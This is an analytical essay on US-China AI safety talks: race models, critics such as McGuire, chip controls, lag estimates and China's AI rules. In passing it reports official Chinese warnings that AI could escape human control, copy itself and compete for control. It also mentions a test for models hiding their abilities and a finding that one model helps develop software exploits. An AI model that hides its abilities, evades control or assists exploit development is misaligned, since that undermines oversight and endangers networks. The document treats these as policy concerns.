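Robert Trager and four colleagues studied the same problem with a formal model of technology races, which Modeling Cooperation explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the model, competing developers can make an AI system perform better by accepting a higher risk of disaster. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, but each developer can then give up some of that safety for more performance to beat its rivals. Competition can cancel the whole gain and leave the world no safer than before.

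But if developers already push performance as far as they can, they have little to gain by taking more risk, so a safety improvement lowers the total danger. Safety knowledge therefore does the most good when it goes to developers who care little about safety, since small improvements can tempt cautious developers to act more recklessly. Chinese companies that are short of advanced chips may be close to their performance limit, which would favour sharing safety knowledge with them, though they could still put their existing models to riskier uses.

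*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states and finds that sharing safety knowledge can leave the world in more danger than before if the states are not yet deploying their riskiest technology. Making that technology safer may persuade them to start. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager on its app, considers a net increase in danger highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions. Sharing is more likely to lose only part of its benefit.

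*Safety Not Guaranteed* also argues that a rival can become less dangerous as it becomes more capable. When two states are moderately hostile, the one behind holds back from risky technology until it catches up. When they are very hostile and the follower is close behind, the follower cuts corners on safety because that is its best chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. China's AI companies are only months behind, so which case applies depends largely on how hostile the two governments are. In the very hostile case, a small capability gain for China could reduce the danger of an accident, although the United States would still lose part of its lead.

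More recent models cover how safety research affects the speed of a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), if two firms' AI gets too far ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would ruin both. Faster safety progress makes them more likely to slow down together, probably because they don't have to wait as long for the research to catch up. Shared safety knowledge could have the same effect on two countries if it sped up safety research in both.

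Safety research achieves much less when nobody slows down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing at full speed, each spending 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising safety spending to 25 percent of computing power at every company lowers that chance to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on the pace of development lowers it to 4.1 percent. Because the 75 percent is a scenario assumption and not an estimate, the comparison between the two policies is more informative than either resulting figure.

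Gan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). If both countries pause developing more capable AI but continue safety research, neither falls behind a rival that is still advancing. Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable to both and reduces the temptation to break it. Together, the models suggest that sharing works best when the safety gain is large, when the rival is already taking as much risk as it can, or when both sides also agree to slow down. Sheehan's plan includes no agreement to slow down, so it would have to rely on the other two conditions.

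### Fear of a reckless rival

A government that thinks its rival is ignoring safety has a reason to ignore safety too, since caution would only slow it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may have to choose between advancing their AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think other countries have no comparable measures. Sheehan expects leaders to assume the worst if they know nothing about the other side's tests and safeguards.

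Governments have trouble judging a rival's AI from outside. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. Brundage and Werner write that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, they might respond with anything from cutting corners on safety to war. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not aim to threaten the Party's rule.

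*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that rivals respond to each other in this way. People played a race game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Their unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent had done, but their general willingness to take risks did not predict those choices. The study's two pre-registered hypotheses, about that willingness and the game's level of risk, both failed, so the finding about race position needs a further test. Governments also have more time to think than the players did, and far more at stake.

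Information can also make a race worse, because a government that learns its rival is close behind may speed up. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability in its own system and must decide whether to warn others. A warning helps them defend themselves, but it also reveals how far the laboratory has advanced, which may lead a competitor to make its next investment sooner. In the model, more advanced laboratories lose more from this, so they keep quiet more often.

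Even so, in Haotian Ding's model, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if laboratories send them only to prevent a shared accident. Outside rewards can change that result, because a laboratory may then send a warning that does more to speed up its rival than to prevent harm. This gives some support to Sheehan's rule against bargaining, since a government that shared warnings in return for trade concessions would have a reason to send them even when they increased the danger.

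The kind of information the two sides exchange therefore matters. An account of how China tests its models may reassure Americans without revealing how capable the models are. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests going further by exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates on the abilities of unreleased AI. This would prepare the two countries to verify a later agreement and help each see whether the other was close to building something catastrophic. But it would also show each side who was ahead, and the locations would be useful to anyone planning an attack.

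Some Americans want to learn about China's AI for competitive reasons. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, calls dialogue a form of "self-preservation". She said that talks show Americans where China's AI is going and help them understand its vulnerabilities, and even how to exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say less.

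### Learning from China's rules

The United States could also learn something useful from talks. Over the past four years China has built what Sheehan calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, and he thinks it did so without dramatically slowing innovation. Developers must register their models with regulators and have them tested. Experts from companies, universities and government write the technical standards. The early rules were meant to control the content AI systems showed the public. But regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to restrict companion chatbots, and they are starting to write safeguards for AI agents.

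Americans might learn from China's experience with incident reporting, for example. RAND found in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. Chinese regulators should by now know which incidents companies report, which they tend to hide and how many reports are useful. The subject has become more urgent since September 2026, when six American companies signed a White House accord that, as Gan describes it, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties.

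Much of this experience may not help the United States. China built its system partly to censor speech, and it relies on a degree of state power over companies that most Americans would reject. Sheehan agrees that the United States shouldn't copy the system and recommends borrowing only parts of it. Experience checking a chatbot's political answers may also be little help in testing whether a model can design a pathogen.

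Americans can also read China's published rules without talks. A dialogue would be most useful for learning what the documents leave out, such as which tests failed to catch dangerous models, though Chinese officials may not want to discuss their failures. This is still the least risky of the four reasons to act on, because asking how another country's rules work gives away very little.

### Contact before a crisis

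The last argument is that governments need to build relationships before an emergency because they will not have time during one. RAND bases this on the history of nuclear locks, in which earlier contact between specialists helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union. It recommends that Americans get to know Chinese AI safety experts now, even if the meetings only restate what both sides already agree on. Those experts could later tell their own government whether an American warning was technically plausible.

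Contact of this kind can lapse, and it does not guarantee that anyone will answer in a crisis, as the failed calls of 1999 and 2023 showed. The United States and China jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry has since derailed their official work on the subject. But experts from both countries met at the centre on July 28 and 29, 2026, for an unofficial dialogue that has continued on and off since 2018. If official talks on AI broke down in the same way, contacts between specialists might survive, but they would have to begin while both governments were still willing to allow them.

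## Why do critics expect safety talks to fail or to help Beijing?

The most fully argued sceptical case is the one that McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. It has five steps:

- China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States in AI than about the risks the two countries share.
- They see safety talks as a way to get the technology they need to catch up.
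- China distrusts arms control and has a poor record of keeping the arms control promises it makes.
- Nobody could verify an agreement that limited China's AI.
- Beijing will therefore bargain seriously only when the American lead is much wider and still growing.

McGuire still supports a regular dialogue limited to safety, which he thinks could build relationships and prepare for real negotiations later. He also accepts that both countries want to keep terrorists from using an AI model to build a biological weapon, and that they will eventually have to cooperate to prevent it. But he doesn't expect talks alone to change China's behaviour, so he would combine them with export controls that close every existing loophole.

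### Catching up comes first

There is good evidence that Beijing puts catching up first. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and treats calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was even advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up.

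Other evidence suggests that Chinese researchers and some Party writers also take the risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his own company's. A column in Jewish World Review cites a count by the research group Concordia AI showing that China's monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

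A government can care about a danger and still care more about winning. The American government seems to have the same priorities, since Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." McGuire's claim is therefore a good reason to expect China to refuse limits on its AI, but a much weaker reason to expect it to refuse to compare tests for dangerous abilities, because comparing tests wouldn't slow China down.

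### Talks as a route to technology

McGuire bases his claim that China uses talks to seek technology on the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls while American experts tried to discuss shared risks. Singer, who supports dialogue, describes the meeting similarly. But one meeting is weak evidence for a general rule, and the complaints achieved nothing because the United States refused to trade chips for safety. The meeting is a reason to keep chips off the agenda, which both McGuire and his opponents want.

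Talks could also raise China's standing, even if it gained no technology from them. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, regards as a challenge to the British and American AI Safety Institutes (NIPP, 2026). Regular meetings with Washington might strengthen China's claim to a joint role in writing the world's AI rules. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit this by keeping the Chinese organisation on a separate track from the bilateral talks.

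### China's arms control record

McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. He adds that Chinese leaders never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The year after that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

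China's worst record is on exports. In 1992 it promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile sales, and in 1993 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile technology sent to Pakistan. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for machines that enrich uranium. But in 1997 China promised the Clinton administration not to start new nuclear projects with Iran. It largely kept that promise, although Chinese companies continued to sell Iran missile technology.

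China's promise about Iran was narrow, and American intelligence could watch for new nuclear plants. China also benefited, because the assurance helped open the way to American civilian nuclear technology. The case counts against McGuire's view that China's compliance is simply poor. But it also suggests that China keeps promises when they are part of a bargain, and most supporters of AI talks want to avoid such bargains.

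China's record on limiting its own weapons supports McGuire. China has signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests but, like the United States, has not ratified it, and it has never accepted a cap on the number of its nuclear warheads. In 2020 it refused to join American-Russian arms talks, saying its arsenal was far smaller. Being behind would probably lead China to reject a cap on AI as well.

China also suspended arms control consultations with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. A similar suspension is a more immediate worry for the AI dialogue than cheating, since a modest exchange involves few commitments to break but can still stop because of an unrelated dispute.

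### What an outsider could check

McGuire says that any agreement would be "impossible to verify", but the difficulty of verification depends on what the two sides agree to do. Neither can inspect the software in the other's nuclear command system, yet both said in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's, and each already thought restraint was a good idea. Verification matters much more when a government has promised to give up something it wants, such as a more capable model.

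Outsiders can also test many Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because anyone can download them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model would help users develop software exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than comparison models from the US. American officials could use these findings to challenge a Chinese claim that GLM-5.2 was safe. But outsiders can't test unreleased models this way, and China has no equivalent way to examine closed American models such as Mythos.

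McGuire's own plan depends on some form of verification. He expects China to comply with an agreement made while the United States had a wide lead, because China would fear that superior American AI would detect any cheating. That would mean verification is possible after all, at least for the side that is ahead. China would have to accept limits that Washington could check, with much less ability to check Washington's compliance.

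### How large is the American lead?

In May 2026, McGuire put China eight months behind the United States but did not explain how he got that figure. Later estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries, because nearly all of China's leading models are open-weight, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the best closed models are American.

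*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The strongest open-weight model on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on November 4, and it grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time. The measured lag therefore depends partly on the date of measurement.

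The trend in hacking is different. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from an American research group, puts the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months in October on an index of cyber abilities alone, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two Chinese models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months that the institute had measured through most of 2025.

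| Estimate | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | May | China and the United States in AI, no method given | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Best open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
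| Raschka | December | Best open-weight and publicly available closed models, general ability | 3 months |

These figures make an eight-month lead look high, but they don't rule it out. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos on April 7 and released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, on June 9. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5 in April, counting from the public release leaves out nine weeks of the American lead. A similar delay before Fable 5.1 would raise Raschka's figure from three months to about five.

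Estimates of how dangerous Chinese AI is to American networks also depend on the test used. The Epoch AI figures suggest that China lags further in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which performed like an American model from December 2025 overall and like one from February 2026 in hacking.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out how much AI each country can run. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. A country can match a rival's model three months later and still run far fewer copies of it, which matters if the copies are agents searching for weaknesses in thousands of networks.

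### Could export controls make the lead much wider?

McGuire thinks tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, which he calls "an eternity in AI development". He also says that the capability of AI models doubles every four months. Taken literally, this means a three-month lead would make the leader's models about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's, an eight-month lead four times, an 18-month lead about 23 times and a 24-month lead 64 times. McGuire doesn't say how he measures capability, so these multiples explain why his plan is appealing but don't show that it would work.

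McGuire gives no method for his forecast either. If the present lead is three to seven months, controls would have to add between 11 and 21 months to reach his target. The months since May are not a fair test of his forecast, because the United States has not closed all the loopholes he lists, which include smuggling and renting American chips through cloud services. In January, it had also approved limited sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. But chip controls alone would not stop distillation, which he names as one of China's ways of catching up.

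### Would a wider lead make China bargain?

Bessent agrees with McGuire that the American lead helps. Domino Theory reports that he told CNBC the talks would be different if China had such a lead. Anthropic also favors a wide lead, arguing that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe. *Before parity*, an essay in the China Books Review, proposes using the American advantage differently, by combining restraint with an offer of "conditional cooperation".

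The Cold War record is mixed on whether a weaker rival bargains more seriously. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. It accepted the partial test ban in 1963 while still well behind, but signed its first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. A government that is behind may want limits on its rival, as McGuire expects, or it may decide to spend whatever it takes to catch up.

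The United States would also have to remain willing to bargain. McGuire thinks China would accept strict terms in return for "even modest constraints" on American AI, but an administration with a two-year lead would have little reason to agree to any constraints. Trump already opposes global rules that could constrain American companies. A wider lead also would not protect anyone from accidents at those companies, which were responsible for the break-ins of July 2026.

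### The case for having no talks

Blumenthal goes further than McGuire and doubts that the two countries should hold talks at all. He told Semafor that they were "more competing than cooperating" and that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". If his doubts about China are justified and he is right that intellectual property theft is likely, Americans would risk theft at every meeting and get promises of little value in return.

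Many Americans share his suspicion of Chinese companies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of closing the gap with help from the Communist Party, "often using highly suspicious means". Contacts about safety can also turn into requests for technology. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese think tank asked for access to it. The model would have been as useful for finding weaknesses to attack as for finding and repairing weaknesses in Chinese software.

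Anthropic refused, which shows that Americans can turn down such requests without ending all contact. Smuggling and distillation, which McGuire counts among China's main methods, don't require meeting American officials, so cancelling the talks would not stop them. Cancelling would remove the smaller risk that an American specialist says too much about how a test works or which attacks succeeded. To reduce that risk, Singer proposes that officials work with AI companies beforehand to decide what delegates must not reveal.

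Refusing to talk also carries risks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without discussing the dangers. He values unofficial dialogue but thinks it can't replace direct contact between governments, even if official talks achieve little at first.

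### Exchange without trust

In a direct reply to McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander accept that China won't agree to limits on its AI and conclude that the two governments shouldn't negotiate any. They propose that specialists instead compare how they find and reduce a short list of dangers, such as hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could bring down critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to do anything in return for what it learned.

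If a Chinese laboratory describes a new way to test whether a model hides its abilities, American engineers can try the method on their own models and keep it if it works. They don't need to know whether the laboratory was honest about its motives, or whether it uses the test itself. If the method is useless, they have lost a few days.

Trust matters more when the information is about the other side's conduct. If Chinese officials say an unreleased model passed every test, Americans can't repeat the tests, and the claim could falsely reassure them. The reply to McGuire therefore works well for methods but less well for assurances like this one.

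This approach also gives up important goals. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out seeking a treaty or even shared norms, and they postpone discussing "red lines" until the two sides have built some trust. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) concede that neither country is ready to slow down. Sheehan calls his own proposal of parallel safety work "modest and pragmatic but vital". If a Chinese company decided to release a dangerous model, this kind of exchange would give Washington no way to stop it except persuasion.

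MacCarthy and Schonander also disagree with McGuire less than it first appears. They present him as wanting an arms control negotiation, but he says Trump's aim in Beijing should not be a safety agreement. For the next year or two, all three would have the United States and China hold much the same meetings, on safety alone, with export controls off the agenda. They disagree about what should happen outside those meetings. McGuire considers tighter export controls essential to any later agreement, while MacCarthy and Schonander treat them as a separate question.

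### Chips for safety

A proposed bargain called "chips for safety" would bring export controls back into the talks. The United States would let China buy more advanced AI chips if China promised stronger safety measures.

Sebastian Mallaby, a British journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, is one of the few participants in the American debate who would consider trading away export controls for a safety agreement with China. In an interview with The Wire China, he called the controls "an act of aggression" and said they had not stopped China from building powerful AI. He wants an agreement like those the United States and the Soviet Union made on nuclear weapons. If the controls are failing, his argument makes some sense, since Washington would do better to trade them away while China still wants them gone. China's short lag behind the United States supports his claim about the controls,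 but it doesn't show that they had no effect, because nobody knows how close China would be with unlimited chips.

McGuire rejects trading chips for safety measures because the bargain would help China catch up and leave the United States hoping that China kept its word. After the chips were delivered, China could abandon a safety measure at any time, perhaps without anyone noticing, and the United States could not easily take the chips back. Washington could sell the chips in small batches and stop if China broke its promise, but it would still need a way to detect the violation.

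Supporters of dialogue have other reasons to reject trading chips for safety. Sheehan argues that governments carry out concessions half-heartedly. Singer opposes both that trade and any grand bargain to end the competition in AI. MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose offering China better chips in return for restrictions on its open-weight models. They warn Washington against using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which Beijing already suspects it of doing. A bargain over chips would turn every discussion of risk into a negotiation over what each side gets in return, and would give each side a reason to exaggerate the burden of its own safety measures.

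### Too little for the risk

Other critics think modest talks are not ambitious enough. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article published before the September summit, calls the present situation "unacceptable". It urges Trump to secure a strong international agreement that would end the race before people lose control of AI.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the argument in more detail. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that American officials might ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks. The Center considers this insufficient after the July break-ins. It cites an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI could soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. The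 Center argues that methods of control need time to catch up and that competition makes that time scarce. MacCarthy and Schonander's gradual approach to building trust would use much of it.

The Center proposed five results for September:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing development;
- a working group on how each side could pace development, with a date for its next meeting;
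- a joint declaration that researchers should publish their work on aligning and controlling AI;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the danger of losing control.

The incident channel agreed in September resembles the red phone, and the recurring dialogue could become the working group. Neither government has said the dialogue will cover the pace of development, however, and the two have announced no shared definition, no commitment to publish research and no joint statement by the leaders on loss of control. Officials thus accepted the least demanding parts, roughly as McGuire would have predicted.

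The Center's most practical proposal is to publish research on control, because the United States could do this alone. The Center argues that control techniques give no lasting competitive advantage and that everyone would benefit if Chinese developers built them into open-weight models. The Center is probably too confident, since better control could also make a Chinese model more useful to companies and armies.

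The Center would begin the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions from the Chinese delegation. The incident did far less damage than a nuclear crisis would, but it is the closest thing yet to the shared scare that McGuire thinks Chinese leaders lack. The Americans would then ask directly whether China was open to ways of slowing AI development. If China said no, that would support McGuire's account of Beijing's priorities, and the United States would lose almost nothing by asking. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because China might welcome a slowdown that mainly held back the leading country.

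## What does China want from AI safety talks?

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that Beijing had published no agenda for the AI dialogue as of September 2026, which left the United States to propose many of the subjects. Outsiders therefore have to infer China's aims from what its leaders say, what the state requires of companies at home and how its negotiators behave. The danger of people losing control of AI is prominent in Chinese speeches and official essays. It is much less prominent in the rules that bind companies, and almost absent from the public record of what Chinese negotiators have asked for.

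### What Chinese leaders say

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi devoted one of four parts to AI safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, and said AI must always remain under human control, a phrase he repeated beside Trump in September. The other three parts covered open innovation, exchange between civilisations and global governance. The speech was also diplomacy, because the audience included foreign leaders whose countries China wanted in a new AI organisation.

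The most alarming official text is a November essay in the Party journal *Qiushi*, signed Qing Yuan, or 青原 (2026). The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Eleven days later the journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors were evidently comfortable with it.

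But Qing Yuan gives that warning only one sentence, and spends far more space on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the export controls of "certain countries". The essay recommends starting with "low-sensitivity" cooperation, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services that improve daily life. These are uses of AI that would not make a frontier model safer. American supporters of non-sensitive cooperation usually mean work on AI safety itself, such as comparing incident reports, so the two governments could endorse almost the same phrase while planning different projects. The essay lists joint risk assessment, which many Americans would like to begin with, among the fields where distrust has made cooperation difficult.

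In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This gives Beijing a practical reason to want warnings about American models, whatever it thinks of more distant dangers.

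*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that Chen's essay listed political security first among six categories of risk, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more Chinese-made technology, but not slower development. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises more of it may be thinking of an AI model escaping human control, a hacked power grid or a threat to Party rule.

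### What the state requires of companies

China's rules are better evidence of its priorities than speeches, because companies must spend time and money to comply with them. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the registration and testing system and also polices online speech.

Sheehan describes the pattern of China's AI regulation as "control, harness, govern" in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation with Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council. Regulators first focused on controlling online content, from 2021 to 2023. They then encouraged the whole economy to adopt AI, and have only recently turned to its wider effects on society.

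| Measure | What it asks for | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | Clearance from the CAC for generative AI services | Mostly political and other prohibited content |
| Labelling rules | Marks on AI-generated material | Deception and public opinion |
| Rules on human-like AI, April 2026 | Protections for users of companion chatbots | Addiction and harm to minors |
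| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, with final decisions left to the user | Security flaws and "operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | A shared list of risks and ways to reduce them, as a basis for standards | Many risks, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control |

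The framework contains the clearest official thinking on catastrophe. Its 2024 version said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and introduced a system for grading risks. When Sheehan asked people involved in the drafting what the new language meant, they told him the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

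The framework is a guide to risks, and a company that ignores its warnings about loss of control is probably in less trouble than one whose chatbot says something politically unacceptable about the Party. Lee writes that Chinese developers fear political violations most, because these can jeopardise their future business. Sheehan judged in May that Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was far below the level of their American competitors'. He suggested that Chinese companies do little voluntary testing because they already do so much compulsory testing. Some may do more than they reveal, since DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

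Incident reporting is further along. China's AI regulations already require it in some form, but reporting across borders is much less consistent. Qing Yuan complains that countries have different rules for reporting software flaws, and says that in 2026 the same defects in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries because the information was not shared. A common reporting format would address this complaint, and it is closer to what Americans want than anything on the essay's low-sensitivity list.

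The rules may soon become more demanding. Sheehan points to a new group that writes technical standards for AI safety. It is led by Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, and the lab takes extreme risks more seriously than most Chinese institutions. The Straits Times reports that a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law. In November the country's planning agency promised to accelerate the legislation and to set safety standards for AI systems from development to use. If the law requires developers to test for loss of control before release and lets regulators stop a model that fails, the concern in the *Qiushi* warning will have become policy.

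Any such duty would compete with the government's strong push for AI adoption. Its "AI+" programme aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee therefore describes the main Chinese debate as control versus speed, whereas Americans debate safety versus speed.

### What Chinese negotiators do

American accounts conflict on how much Beijing wanted these talks. McGuire writes that China has long sought a dialogue on AI. Gewirtz, who worked in the same administration, recalls in ChinaTalk that Biden's officials got a "cold shoulder" when they first proposed the subject. Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and did not want to discuss safety in the middle of a contest.

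The two accounts mostly describe different periods, with Gewirtz roughly right about the beginning and McGuire about recent years. According to Gewirtz, Beijing changed its mind when it saw that other countries expected the two leading AI powers to act, and that it had little to lose by talking. By November 2023 Xi had agreed to the Geneva meeting. The Trump administration then lost interest, with Vice-President JD Vance and others openly mocking AI safety, and for a time China was the more willing side. In May 2026 Beijing presented the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit before Washington did. But Sheehan's impression was that even then the Americans were the ones pressing to discuss safety, although he said he had no inside information.

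The order of events matters to McGuire's larger argument because Chinese leaders would probably have accepted the first invitation if they had always regarded safety talks as a way to get technology. They seem to have agreed later out of concern for China's standing, and then used the Geneva meeting to complain about chips.

Chips have since become less urgent. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the controls were notably absent from the May summit, in part because China was moving faster towards making its own chips. Gewirtz adds that Chinese regulators have stopped companies from buying Nvidia chips, for fear of giving Washington leverage. The new friction over chips in Shenzhen shows that Beijing still resents the controls. But since it is turning away some of the chips on offer, it is unlikely to concede much for more of them, which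 makes a "chips for safety" bargain less attractive to China as well as to the United States.

It is also unclear how much China cares about Bessent's preferred subject, keeping powerful models away from terrorists. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Americans expect attacks by foreign terrorists, while Chinese officials who feel besieged are usually thinking of the United States. Gewirtz disagreed because he considers the Party unusually preoccupied with worst cases of every kind. The official statement from the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks, so Chinese officials can discuss the subject without departing from their stated position.

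The negotiators' clearest gain has been the dialogue itself. A commentary from Fudan University described the May summit as valuable for keeping the two sides talking and for a shared understanding of "bottom lines", but did not predict breakthroughs. This is consistent with Geopolitechs's inference, based on the Geneva delegation, that Beijing uses AI talks largely to steady the wider relationship.

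### The Chinese case against the American approach

Chinese critics suspect that the United States will use AI safety as another way to contain China. Their strongest recent evidence is Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, which argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, the essay called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay, and the nationalist newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". The newspaper was also critical when American politicians rejected any slowdown because China would overtake the United States. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who said that both American camps wanted to contain China.

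*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that these replies are not a final refusal to cooperate. Official attacks focused on how Amodei described China and barely addressed a slowdown itself. Some Chinese technologists and policy specialists doubted the American companies' motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. A few influential people said in private conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing development in response. Outsiders cannot check these remarks, and Zhuang and Sheehan stress that the wider community is in no way embracing the idea. But the proposal that Chinese officials rejected came with a plan to hold Chinese companies back, and a better offer could change sceptics' minds.

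Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* draws on unofficial meetings its author attended to describe several further objections. Some Chinese experts ask why the United States should lead a safety conversation when it has no general federal AI law and China has a whole system of rules. Americans at the meetings replied that California has a frontier AI law and that existing consumer protection law applies to AI. Others think Washington has historically asked for guardrails when its technological lead was small and relied on pressure when the lead was large. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead before negotiating does little to reassure them.

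Espionage is the objection that bears most directly on AI safety cooperation. An inspector may need a frontier model's training data, parameters and code to verify that it is safe. Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations and red-teaming would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies, and perhaps on sensitive industrial or government data. They would probably refuse to allow deep inspection of a model's inner workings. American critics of cooperation have the same fear about China. This mutual suspicion rules out the most revealing kinds of collaboration, but still allows the general exchange of methods that Sheehan proposes.

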